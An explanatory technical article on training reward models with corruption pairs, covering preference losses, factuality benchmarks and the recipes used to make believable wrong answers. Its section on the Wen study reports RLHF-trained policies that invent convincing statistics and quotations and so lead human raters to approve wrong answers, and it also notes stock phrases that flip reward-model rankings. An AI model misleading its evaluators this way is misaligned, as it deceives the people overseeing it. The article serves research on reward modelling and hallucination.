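# Training reward models on correct answers that have been deliberately made wrong

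## Reward models and why they miss false statements

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better answers. Chatbot developers use it as a cheap substitute for human judgement. They train the language model that writes the answers, called the policy, to earn high scores. This training is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

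To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and swap its last layer, which predicts the next word, for one that outputs a score. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same question, where a paid rater, a visitor to a public website or another language model has marked the better answer. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models to compare training methods, using two such collections: 270,000 pairs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had judged, and 80,000 pairs picked from existing datasets.

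The simplest way to use the finished reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers, say 16, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the top one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Scoring errors do more harm in reinforcement learning because the policy can shift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

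### Three losses

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gets its examples wrong. Let $x$ be the question, $y_w$ the better answer, $y_l$ the worse one, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ the score that a reward model with adjustable weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$. Everything then turns on the gap

$$\Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

The Bradley-Terry loss, named after two statisticians who modelled paired comparisons in 1952, converts the gap into a probability that $y_w$ is the better answer, and penalises the model when that probability is low:

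$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad L_{BT} = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

Here $\succ$ means "is better than", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. The logarithm is natural. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, which illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The gap $\Delta$ is 0.01, so the probability of preferring the correct sentence is 0.5025 and the loss is 0.688, against 0.693 for equal scores. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66, which makes $\Delta = -0.18$, lowers the probability to 0.455 and raises the loss to 0.787. If training raised the gap to 2, the loss would drop to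 0.127. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, about 0.50 at a gap of 0.01 and 0.12 at a gap of 2, so the pairs that the model cannot yet separate affect training most.

The hinge loss with a margin is blunter:

$$L_{hinge} = \max(0,\; m - \Delta),$$

where $m > 0$ is the margin, the lead that the better answer ought to have. With $m = 1$, a gap of 0.01 costs 0.99 and a gap of 2 costs nothing. Once a pair clears the margin it stops teaching altogether, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss never quite reaches zero.

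Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs directly:

$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Now $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training, gives to the same answer. The constant $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to that reference. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{ref})$ as the score, so a policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Liu and colleagues tested this on four preference datasets. DPO models beat ordinary reward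 models trained on the same data by 2 to 5 percentage points, but did worse than them when the score left out the reference model.

None of the three formulas has a term for truth. Scoring answers by any feature of the text that tends to separate the better ones from the worse ones will lower the loss, and whether truth is one of those features depends on the pairs.

### What counts as a false statement

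A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Depending on the task, the statement is judged against the world or against a source document. A model that dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1899 is wrong about the world, since the tower opened in 1889. A model that summarises a company report and turns a 3 percent rise in profit into 5 percent contradicts the document, whatever the company really earned. A statement can meet one standard and fail the other. If the report misprints a figure, a faithful summary repeats the error, and a summary that silently corrects it is true but has no support in the text.

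Without a search tool, a reward model can check an answer against the world only as far as its weights hold the relevant facts. To check an answer against a document, it needs the document in its input.

### Why ordinary pairs teach truth poorly

Reward models miss false statements partly because the human raters they learn from miss them too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, verbose or flattering to the asker's views. This is partly because raters have too little time to check every claim. An answer of a few hundred words may make thirty claims, and a rater with a few minutes will look up two or three, if any, but can judge fluency just by reading.

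The answer pairs are the other source of the problem. Two answers from different models, or from separate attempts by one model, differ in length, order, tone and layout as well as in their facts. Even if the rater always picks the true answer, the reward model can predict that choice from many other differences, most of them easier to learn than the factual one. A hard negative would force it to learn the factual difference, because a hard negative is a wrong example so close to a right one that telling them apart takes the skill being trained. The two short sentences about the cat make such a pair, but ordinary preference data seldom contain one.

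Liu and colleagues measured the result by writing right and wrong answers in several styles, from a terse summary to a long text with headings and bullet points. The reward model with the best overall average picked the right answer 89.0 percent of the time when the right answer had the richer style, 74.7 percent when the styles matched and 46.6 percent when the wrong answer had the richer style. Guessing would give 50 percent. The 46.6 percent figure is often used to illustrate style bias, but it probably overstates the problem. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks and singled out the pairs behind this figure, because a right answer that is forced to be short can leave out so much that the detailed wrong answer is arguably better despite its planted flaw. The 74.7 percent figure is safer to rely on, and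 it still means the model chose the wrong answer in about one in four pairs with matching styles.

Stock phrases can also change which answer a reward model ranks higher. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives an example about the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The reward model ranked the correct answer, August 2, 1776, above July 4. The ranking reversed when the experimenters added a warning about possibly misleading content to the correct answer and a remark about being helpful and safe to the wrong one. This example was chosen because it worked, so it doesn't show how often such phrases reverse a ranking.

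Ordinary pairs do carry some information about truth. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On factual questions, the best one trained on GPT-4o-judged pairs scored 75.4 percent, and the best one trained on the smaller, curated collection scored 62.5 percent, both far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. But a policy won't necessarily learn this information, and DPO on ordinary pairs can even make a policy less truthful, as a test in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) illustrates.

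### The Wen study and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues studied how training a model with reinforcement learning affects the people who judge its outputs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and a coding model of similar size to write programs. The reward for the story task came either from a model of human judgements on that task or from a general reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The reward for programs was whether they passed the two easiest tests, a proxy for the quick checks that people make. Then 35 hired readers, with three minutes per question, and 10 student programmers, with ten minutes per program, judged outputs from before and after PPO.

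| Setup | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the policy's answers were correct. The trained policy invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, whereas the earlier version had often contradicted itself. The team also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on these policies.

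In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models in the story task received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could reward only how the argument sounded. The code also cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) to a few hundred before the policy saw it, which by GPT-4o's estimate made 86 to 88 percent of the questions unanswerable. In the re-run of the original setup, the policy settled on always answering "A" or always answering "B".

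When both models were given the full stories, and the setup also used a newer Llama and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text. But when they kept the newer model and cut the stories again in a control run, the pattern did not return, although accuracy stayed near chance. Something else in the new setup must have helped remove the pattern.

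The re-analysis covers one of the three setups and does not repeat the human study. For the programs, it reports that roughly a third of the prompts were cut short, but it includes no new training run. The measurements in the table therefore still hold. People did approve more wrong answers from those policies, but it is unclear whether a competently built RLHF pipeline would produce such policies. The original study's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier work had not had the whole story either, and much real rating is done under similar conditions. The two sides largely agree that a reward model that cannot check a claim will reward plausible claims.

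### How well current reward models do

The factuality part of RewardBench 2 is the most direct measurement of how often reward models miss false statements. It has 475 questions from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Among the 21 leading models in the table that Malik and colleagues published in June 2025, scores run from 67.4 to 87.2 percent, so the models failed to pick the accurate answer in 13 to 33 percent of cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a dedicated reward model and the leader on the full benchmark, scored 84.6 on factuality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a general model acting as judge, scored 82.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score.

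These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. More than half of the wrong answers come from language models told to insert subtle errors, and reward models catch such errors more easily than those that language models make unprompted. The score of the leading model, Skywork, should be discounted further. On benchmark items whose official label Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong, it agreed with the wrong label 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Either some test items had leaked into its training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but the responses alone don't show which. The same audit found that reward models were relatively stronger on preference tests than on tests with a fixed right answer. However, the gap was modest and the clearest cases were in mathematics, so this is weak evidence about knowledge of the world.

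Length adds another difficulty. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted single errors at different places in long answers and found that detection depended on the error's position. For language models acting as judges, it also depended on the answer's length. Reward models that output only a score were less affected by length.

Even rewards designed for factuality can have this problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several and concludes that they favor length, format or brevity instead of factual accuracy. One of them increases with the number of filler claims in an answer, because its term for factual accuracy outweighs its term for relevance.

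Corruption pairs address this problem through the training data. Each pair consists of a correct answer and a copy with one or more facts deliberately made wrong but still believable, and the reward model learns to score the original higher. If both answers have the same length, tone and layout, the model can only tell them apart by their facts.

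## How a correct answer is made wrong but believable

The corruptor is the program or language model that makes the wrong copy of a correct answer. It has to make thousands of these copies without a person reading every one. Researchers first used simple rules and later language models, which had some of the same problems.

### Earlier corruptors

In 2005 Noah Smith and Jason Eisner introduced contrastive estimation, a way to train a statistical model of language on unlabelled sentences. They made damaged copies of each real sentence, for example by deleting a word or swapping two adjacent words, and trained the model to give the real sentence a larger share of the probability. The kind of damage determines what the model has to learn, so if every copy has its words in the wrong order, the model learns about word order.

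Antoine Bordes and colleagues applied the idea to facts in 2013. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of two things and the relation between them, such as (Paris, located in, France). They replaced one of the two things at random, which might give (Paris, located in, Peru), and trained a model using a hinge loss with a margin to separate the real triple from the corrupted one. Most random replacements are absurd and easy to reject, but a few are true by accident, such as (Lyon, located in, France). During testing, the team could leave out accidental truths already in the graph, but no graph lists every fact.

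FactCC, which Wojciech Kryściński and colleagues built in 2019, checks summaries against news articles. To make its training data, the team took sentences from articles and altered them by rule, swapping a name or number for another one in the same article, changing a pronoun, or adding or removing a "not". There is little doubt that the article supports the unaltered sentence, since it was copied from there. The team also translated sentences into another language and back, and labelled these rewordings as correct, so that a change of wording alone did not signal an error.

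### The list-corrupt-rewrite recipe

FactCC's rules work on single sentences. A long answer needs several changes that fit together, and Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, left that work to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The team, at Microsoft Research, was training a small reward model, and corrupted answers were one of its six kinds of training data. It took the questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and made corrupted answers for 50,000 of them. The procedure had four steps:

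1. The team sent the question to the Bing search engine and had ChatGPT write an answer from the passages that came back.
2. ChatGPT listed the factual claims in the answer that someone could check.
3. It corrupted some of these claims in a believable way, by inverting their meaning, changing their numbers or substituting related concepts.
4. It rewrote the whole answer around the corrupted claims.

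A single prompt, containing the question, the passages and the answer, covered steps 2 to 4.

An invented answer might make three claims: water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, it boils at about 93°C at 2,000 metres, and the cause is lower air pressure. Inverting the first claim gives "a higher temperature". Changing the number gives 83°C. Substituting a related concept gives "lower humidity" as the cause. Any one of these changes makes a decent wrong answer, but "a higher temperature" and 83°C contradict each other, since water boils at 100°C at sea level. The rewriting step has to remove such contradictions. Otherwise, a reward model can reject the answer for being inconsistent, without using any information about how altitude affects boiling.

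Rosset and colleagues started from answers written with search results because these contained more factual statements to corrupt. One sample question was whether a seven-day working week hurts productivity. Without search, ChatGPT wrote that research is limited and that long hours can lead to burnout. With search, it gave figures, including a 35 percent higher risk of stroke for people who work 55 hours or more a week. A corruptor can change 35 to 15, but a phrase like "can lead to burnout" is hard to corrupt subtly. The search results also give the original answer some support, although a web page can be wrong and ChatGPT can misread it.

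The team used a list of claims because asking directly for a false answer worked badly. Models trained to follow instructions resisted writing false information, and using the list worked best of the several methods the team tried. The paper gives no refusal rates and doesn't explain why the list helped. Being told to edit a list of claims may resemble an ordinary rewriting exercise, which the models weren't trained to refuse.

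Rosset and colleagues describe the results as provably wrong, which is too strong, because no step compares the corrupted claims with the evidence. The prompt also tells ChatGPT to include "both obvious and subtle flaws" in the final rewrite, which works against the prompt's purpose, because a hard negative should not have obvious flaws.

In training, Rosset and colleagues ranked each corrupted answer below both its original and an answer that ChatGPT had written without search. The second comparison is between separately written texts, so it reintroduces the differences in length and wording that corruption should remove.

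### The two printed examples

In one of the two examples Rosset and colleagues print, the user asks for the English equivalent of "only iron can cut iron". The original answer is "it takes one to know one", and the corrupted answer is "it takes one to know none". The team admires this change because adding a single letter flips the meaning. It is close to the smallest change possible, and it leaves length, tone and layout as they were.

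However, the original answer is probably wrong. English speakers say "it takes one to know one" to accuse someone of having the same fault they have just pointed out in another person. The iron saying means that only something equally hard can overcome a hard thing. "Fight fire with fire" and the old proverb "diamond cuts diamond" are closer. If the original is wrong, both answers in the pair are wrong, and training on the pair's label teaches the reward model to prefer a familiar wrong answer to an unfamiliar one.

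The corrupted version isn't very believable either. "It takes one to know none" is not an English saying, and it hardly means anything, let alone the opposite of the original. A reward model could reject it because the word sequence is rare, without having learned either proverb. Another real proverb with a different meaning, such as "birds of a feather flock together", would have made a harder pair.

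The other example concerns the negative environmental effects of aluminium coffee pods. The original answer is about 170 words long, with an opening line, six numbered points and a conclusion. The corrupted answer is two paragraphs of prose, about 115 words long. A reward model can tell the two apart by length or by the numbered list. It can also use relevance, because the corrupted answer opens with the *positive* effects of the pods, which the user did not ask about.

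Some of the corrupted claims are absurd. One is that transporting the pods adds to greenhouse gas emissions and air pollution, "but in a good way", and another is that recycling them contributes to "the growing solution of waste and pollution". ChatGPT seems to have inverted nearly every claim it could, including those with no believable opposite. The instruction to include obvious flaws may have encouraged this.

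The original answer also has a problem, because it calls aluminium a known neurotoxin that has been linked to Alzheimer's disease. Aluminium can damage the nervous system at high doses, and researchers have debated a connection with Alzheimer's since the 1960s, but they have not established that everyday exposure causes the disease. "Linked" is literally defensible, but most readers will take it as a warning. The corrupted answer leaves this claim out, so on this point the answer labelled as better is the worse one.

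It is also unclear what the corruptor was given to work on. Neither printed original cites a passage, although the prompt for answers with search told ChatGPT to cite any passages it used. The corrupted coffee-pod answer discusses transport and the leaching of aluminium into soil, but the printed original mentions neither. ChatGPT may have invented these points, or it may have corrupted a different answer from the printed one. Two examples can't show how common any of these faults are among the 50,000, but presumably the team chose them as good illustrations.

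### Other corruptors

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* proposes F-DPO, a variant of DPO that uses a much shorter procedure. A language model receives the question and the correct answer, without a list of claims or evidence, and is told to rewrite the answer into a subtly incorrect version that has two or three factual errors but remains fluent, confident and plausible. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) gives the model a question and some reference passages, without the correct answer, and directly requests a "plausible but incorrect answer". Its generator was trained for the task, so this doesn't show that ordinary chatbots comply. Still, direct requests evidently can work, and the resistance that Rosset and colleagues met probably came from the models and prompts they tried in 2023.

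The list of claims also records each claim before and after the change, so a builder can check the changes one by one. F-DPO's prompt produces only two complete texts, and the builder has to compare them to find what changed.

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) corrupts summaries of news articles in two stages. First, the text-analysis library spaCy picks out names, dates, amounts and similar items. A language model then supplies "a close but different value" for each item, which replaces the original in the summary. Every other word stays the same, so this stage is about as clean as FactCC's rules. But the model is given only the list of items, not the summary, so its replacements can be inconsistent. "Maria Lopez" and a later "Lopez" can become "Maria Garcia" and "Perez", and a person's age and year of birth can stop matching.

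In the second stage, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters paraphrases between one sentence and the whole summary. This is meant to add statements that the article doesn't support, but the prompt contains no instruction to add falsehoods. The model is told to preserve the meaning and allowed to add "relevant details or insights" that fit the original intent, so it might add something unsupported, something true and supported, or nothing. The replaced names and numbers still make the summary wrong, so the pair is still somewhat useful, but the paraphrase may add only a difference in style. FactCC reworded sentences on the correct side too, but here only the wrong summary is paraphrased, so its style can reveal that it is the wrong one.

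Code allows the smallest changes. For example, a program can find the largest number in a list by checking whether each item is greater than the largest so far. Changing "greater than" to "less than" makes it find the smallest number instead. The training data for *RM-R1* (2025), a reward model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, includes 8,000 code pairs made by deliberately adding bugs to programs. Comments about the errors were removed, because a model that inserts a bug may also leave a note explaining it. An audit of preference data found code pairs that differ by a single token.

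| Corruptor | Starting text | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | Long answer written with search results | Some listed claims, then the wording of the whole answer | Layout and length can change too |
| F-DPO | Answer that a model has labelled factual | Two or three facts, in one rewrite | No record of the changes |
| Lakara and colleagues | Summary of a news article | Names, dates and numbers, then the wording of some sentences | The paraphrase may add style and no falsehood |
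| Code pairs in *RM-R1* | Program | Deliberate bugs | Leftover comments, or a change with no effect |

### The settings

The number of errors affects how hard a pair is to rank. If a long answer has only one error, a reward model has to find it, but if there are ten, it can miss most of them and still rank the pair correctly. F-DPO's two or three errors come to one every 33 to 50 words in a 100-word answer, but one every 200 to 300 words in a 600-word answer. *FRED* (2025), which plants errors in financial texts, keeps the density constant by scaling the number of errors to the length of the passage, although errors that models make on their own may not be spread so evenly.

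How hard an error is to spot depends mostly on how far the false claim is from the true one. If a company's profit rose 3 percent, a claim that it rose 300 percent is easier to reject than a claim that it rose 5 percent. But if the change is too small, the altered answer may still pass as correct. For example, changing Mount Everest's height from 8,849 to 8,848 metres gives a figure that reference works used for decades.

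Whoever builds the training data can place errors at random or choose where they go. If the error is always in the opening sentence, a reward model will learn to ignore the rest. Huang and colleagues found that detection depends on an error's position, which shows that models have such weak spots. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) put one to four errors at random places in worked solutions, then tried more elaborate ways of choosing the places, but these did not improve the trained models' ability to correct errors. The models were small and the tasks were multiplication and sudoku, so the result is weak guidance for long factual answers.

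Choosing the error types is harder, because the choice determines what the reward model is trained on. One approach is to copy the mistakes that models already make. For arithmetic reasoning, *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) describes two kinds of error modelled on observed failures: adding a small constant to a number or subtracting one from it, and replacing an operator with its inverse, such as plus with minus. No similarly short list covers the errors in factual answers. A false statement can contradict the source or add something that the source doesn't mention, and a reward model trained only on swapped names and numbers is unlikely to learn to detect additions.

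Asking for many error types at once can also produce the wrong mix. In *Enhancing Arabic Automated Essay Scoring with Synthetic Data and Error Injection* (2025), GPT-4o had to add spelling and grammar errors to essays in set proportions. When the prompt covered all error types together, the similarity between the requested mix and the actual mix never exceeded 20 percent. It reached 86 percent with fewer types, or without the ones that confused the model, and the final method injected one type at a time. A prompt for several kinds of factual error could easily have the same problem, with the model making the easy changes and skipping the others. *FRED* tried to get more variety by using several corruptor models and showing them examples labelled by error type.

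Rewriting one sentence of a correct answer keeps the two texts similar, while rewriting every sentence adds more falsehoods but also more differences in style. Lakara and colleagues compared light and heavy rewriting by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on each and measuring the share of statements in its summaries that the source article supported. With names and numbers also replaced, paraphrasing one sentence gave 0.77, and paraphrasing half or more gave 0.71. The standard deviation of the higher score was 0.04, so this is only weak evidence that lighter changes work better.

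### Three checks that each pair needs

A corruption pair is sound only if the original answer is correct, the change makes it wrong, and the changed answer is still believable. Dataset builders can check all three conditions, but any of these checks can fail.

#### Is the original true?

F-DPO used GPT-4o-mini to label answers as factual or not. Under its strict prompt, an answer fails if it contains any error or is vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. This strictness does little harm when choosing original answers, since it mainly throws away usable ones. The greater risk is that the judge and the writer get the same fact wrong, since a misconception that is common on the web will probably be common in many models.

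If a false original answer is mistaken for a correct one, corrupting it can do more harm than wasting an example, because the corrupted version may be true. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a team negated the answers in three hallucination datasets and had to relabel them, because negation can change whether an answer is a hallucination. Most corruption recipes skip that step. For example, if the original repeats the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains, inverting it gives "people use far more than 10 percent of their brains", which is true. The pair then trains the reward model to score the true answer below the myth.

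#### Does the change make it false?

Bordes and colleagues' problem with Lyon appears here in new forms. A question can have several right answers, so replacing one with another leaves the answer correct. The same thing can also have two names, so "the UK" could count as a wrong answer where the reference has "the United Kingdom". To catch this, *Hallucination Self-Play* uses a model to check whether the supposedly wrong answer mentions the same entity as the right one, including by an abbreviation or alias. But a wrong answer can mention the right entity without giving it as the answer. A checker that looks only for a mention of Canberra would throw out "The capital is Sydney, which replaced Canberra", even though that statement is false.

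When the answer is code, someone building training pairs can run the changed program to see whether it still passes its tests. Some changes have no effect, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" in a program that finds the largest number in a list. Both versions are correct, so a reward model that prefers the original has learned something other than correctness. Tests can also miss a real bug, which makes a good pair look useless.

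In *FormalRx* (2026), about a quarter of the corrupted candidates failed one of two checks. The paper concerns translations of mathematical statements into a formal language that a computer can process. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made 70,000 versions with planted errors from 17,000 correct translations. About a fifth of these did not compile, meaning that the computer rejected them as malformed. A second model checked whether each of the remaining 56,000 or so contained an error and of what type. About 6 percent failed, leaving 52,521. Ordinary prose has no compiler, and its meaning is often less exact than that of a formal statement, so a larger share of corrupted answers could fail there. F-DPO's eight-stage pipeline labels the natural answers before the corruption stage and lists no later check of the corrupted ones.

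#### Is the result still believable?

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), which plants errors in code completions, offers a way to measure this. Several language models judge each corrupted completion, and the *fool rate* is the share of them that call it correct:

$$\text{fool rate} = \frac{\text{judges that call the corrupted answer correct}}{\text{all judges}}.$$

A completion's fool rate is the fraction of judges that accept it as correct. If three of five judges accept it, it scores 0.6. A completion with an invented function named "doFakeStuff" fools none of them and scores 0. Selecting pairs with a high fool rate should give harder negatives. However, a completion that every judge accepts might contain a very subtle error, or it might be correct and mislabelled. Selecting for a higher fool rate will therefore probably bring in more mislabelled pairs, unless something other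 than the judges' verdict confirms that the change made the answer false.

Human preferences are ambiguous in the same way. Rosset and colleagues had people compare 556 answers written with search results to corrupted versions of those answers. The raters preferred the original in 74.5 percent of pairs, and GPT-4 preferred it in 93.2 percent. When raters chose the corrupted answer, it may have deceived them, which would make it a good hard negative, or the original may have been no better, as in the proverb example. Raters also couldn't declare a tie, so some choices may have been close to guesses. The team kept a type of pair if people preferred the intended answer at least 70 percent of the time. The corruption pairs passed as a group, so any bad pairs among them stayed in.

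The most careful procedure is in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which plants errors in medical answers to test how well they are graded. Two models first decide which types of error can apply to an answer. A dosage error, for example, makes sense only if the answer discusses medication. An injection model then plants an error of a type that both models agree on, and tries to keep the rest of the answer unchanged. A program and a language model check each result. If it fails, the injection model gets the reasons and tries once more, and if it fails again, the example is discarded. Clinicians review a subset of the examples that pass. If that subset is a random sample, the share of bad examples in it estimates the share among those the clinicians didn't review.

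## What a reward model can learn from such pairs

The main attraction of corruption pairs is that they are easy to label. Whoever runs the corruptor knows which answer is the original, so no rater has to decide which one is more accurate. Judging separately written answers takes more work, and the judges often disagree. In one test, Rosset and colleagues had at least three people compare each pair of long answers, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers into accurate and inaccurate, had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet check the result, and discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, around 30 percent. A corruption pair doesn't need this judging, as long as the original is correct and the change makes it false.

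The two answers also share a topic and, if the corruptor works well, most of their style. Differences in style can distort a comparison, as *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) illustrates. It tests whether a published reward model, Tulu 3, gives higher scores to answers that stay faithful to the claims in a task than to answers that override them. Answers built from templates, which kept length, register and fluency constant, produced a different result from answers that models had written freely. The paper attributes this to the quality of the freely written unfaithful answers, which were fluent, well-structured corrections.

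*Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (Ceylan and Gutmann, 2018) gives a statistical reason for keeping the wrong examples close to the right ones. Its method trains a model to tell real data points from altered copies, whereas an older method used random points generated independently of the real ones. When the real points lay on a thin ring, most of the random points landed in the empty middle, where they were too easy to reject. The altered copies landed near the ring and reduced the error about tenfold. The older method did better on simple bell-shaped data, where the random points already covered the right region. Correct answers are more like the ring, because they make up a tiny part of all possible texts.

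*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. A reward model scored a correct solution at 3.21, an ordinary wrong one at −3.13, and a wrong one written to look plausible at 3.34. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the plausible wrong solution would affect training about 300 times as strongly as the ordinary one (a gradient of 0.53 against 0.0018). This is an extreme case, since the team had trained the generator of the plausible solution to earn high scores from a reward model. The generator also started from the problem rather than the correct solution, so the two solutions aren't a corruption pair.

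The builder can also choose the errors. Ordinary pairs contain a given kind of mistake only as often as models make it and raters notice it. Someone who knows that a model mixes up drug doses can request thousands of dosage errors, including ones that raters would miss. Comparisons by Rosset and colleagues suggest that raters miss many. When people compared answers that ChatGPT wrote using search results with the most upvoted human answers, they preferred ChatGPT's in 63 percent of 556 pairs. They still preferred ChatGPT's answers in 39 percent of pairs after those answers had been corrupted. The human answer may have been worse for other reasons in some of these pairs, but labels based on the raters' votes would have marked the corrupted answer as better.

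A theoretical argument also supports training on labelled falsehoods. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector that sees one true statement after another and must eventually decide whether a language model ever produces a false one. The paper proves that this is impossible in most cases, roughly because the true statements the detector sees would also fit a larger set of truths. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible in every case the paper's framework covers.

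The proof assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, but sets no limit on how long this takes. A corruptor supplies only the falsehoods it tends to write. The theorem is therefore a good argument for using labelled falsehoods, but not for preferring planted ones to those that models produce by themselves.

### What lowers the loss

Ceylan and Gutmann's mathematics also applies to corruption pairs. Fix a question, and let $p(a)$ be the probability that an original answer is $a$. Let $K(b \mid a)$ be the probability that the corruptor turns $a$ into $b$. Now suppose someone shuffles a pair and removes the labels, leaving two answers, $a$ and $b$. There are two ways the pair could have arisen:

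- $a$ was the original and the corruptor turned it into $b$, which has probability $p(a)K(b \mid a)$.
- $b$ was the original and the corruptor turned it into $a$, which has probability $p(b)K(a \mid b)$.

The probability that $a$ is the original is the first product divided by the sum of both. The odds are the ratio of the two products, and their logarithm is

$$\log \frac{P(a \text{ is the original})}{P(b \text{ is the original})} = \log\big[p(a)K(b \mid a)\big] - \log\big[p(b)K(a \mid b)\big].$$

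No model can do better than this from the two texts alone. The Bradley-Terry loss treats the gap between two scores as log-odds, so the loss is lowest when the gap equals this quantity.

Suppose that, for the question about boiling water at 2,000 metres, 2 percent of originals are a certain sentence with the correct figure, 93°C, and 0.1 percent are the same sentence with 83°C, because the writer made a mistake. The corruptor changes 93 to 83 in 10 percent of cases and 83 to 93 in 5 percent. The probability of getting this pair is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 with the 93°C sentence as the original, and 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 with the 83°C sentence as the original. The odds are therefore 40 to 1 that the 93°C sentence is the original, which is a log-odds of 3.7 and a probability of 0.976. A factor of 20 comes from how often each sentence occurs among the originals, and a factor of 2 from the corruptor's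 habits.

Like the loss formulas, this one has no term for truth. If the writer of the originals had made the mistake 20 times as often as they avoided it, the same training would favour 83°C. Truth affects the result only where it separates originals from corruptions. In a clean dataset, every original is correct and every corruption is wrong, so a model that checked facts perfectly could bring the loss close to zero. So could a model that detected any other feature found in all the corrupted answers and none of the originals.

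In Ceylan and Gutmann's method, the corruption is simple enough to calculate $K$, so they add its contribution to the score gap as a separate term:

$$f(a) - f(b) + \log\frac{K(b \mid a)}{K(a \mid b)}.$$

The scores $f$ then have to represent only $p$. Ordinary reward-model training has no such term, and working out how likely a chatbot is to turn one long answer into another would be difficult. The scores therefore have to account for the corruptor's habits as well. Suppose that the corruptor produces some texts more readily than others, and that a number $g(y)$ measures how readily it produces $y$, so that $K(b \mid a)/K(a \mid b) = g(b)/g(a)$. The best score is then

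$$r(y) = \log p(y) - \log g(y) + c,$$

where $c$ is any constant. An answer scores high if it is common among originals and low if it is the sort of text that the corruptor writes.

A symmetric corruptor is one that turns $a$ into $b$ as readily as $b$ into $a$. One that replaces a digit with another digit at random is an example. The two $K$ terms cancel, leaving

$$r(y) = \log p(y) + c.$$

*A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2024) obtains the same simplification for a broader family of losses. In the boiling-water example, the odds fall from 40:1 to 20:1. A symmetric corruptor's habits don't affect the score, but the score still measures how probable the answer is among originals. If ChatGPT wrote the originals, the score measures how likely ChatGPT is to give that answer, even if the answer is wrong.

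The pairs also do not determine how to rank many answers against each other. If the corruptor changes only numbers, no series of changes turns a terse answer into a detailed one, so the pairs do not determine which should score higher. Best-of-N sampling relies on such comparisons, because the policy writes its N answers separately. A reward model trained only on corruption pairs has to extrapolate to make these comparisons, which is a good reason to mix in other training data, as Rosset and colleagues did.

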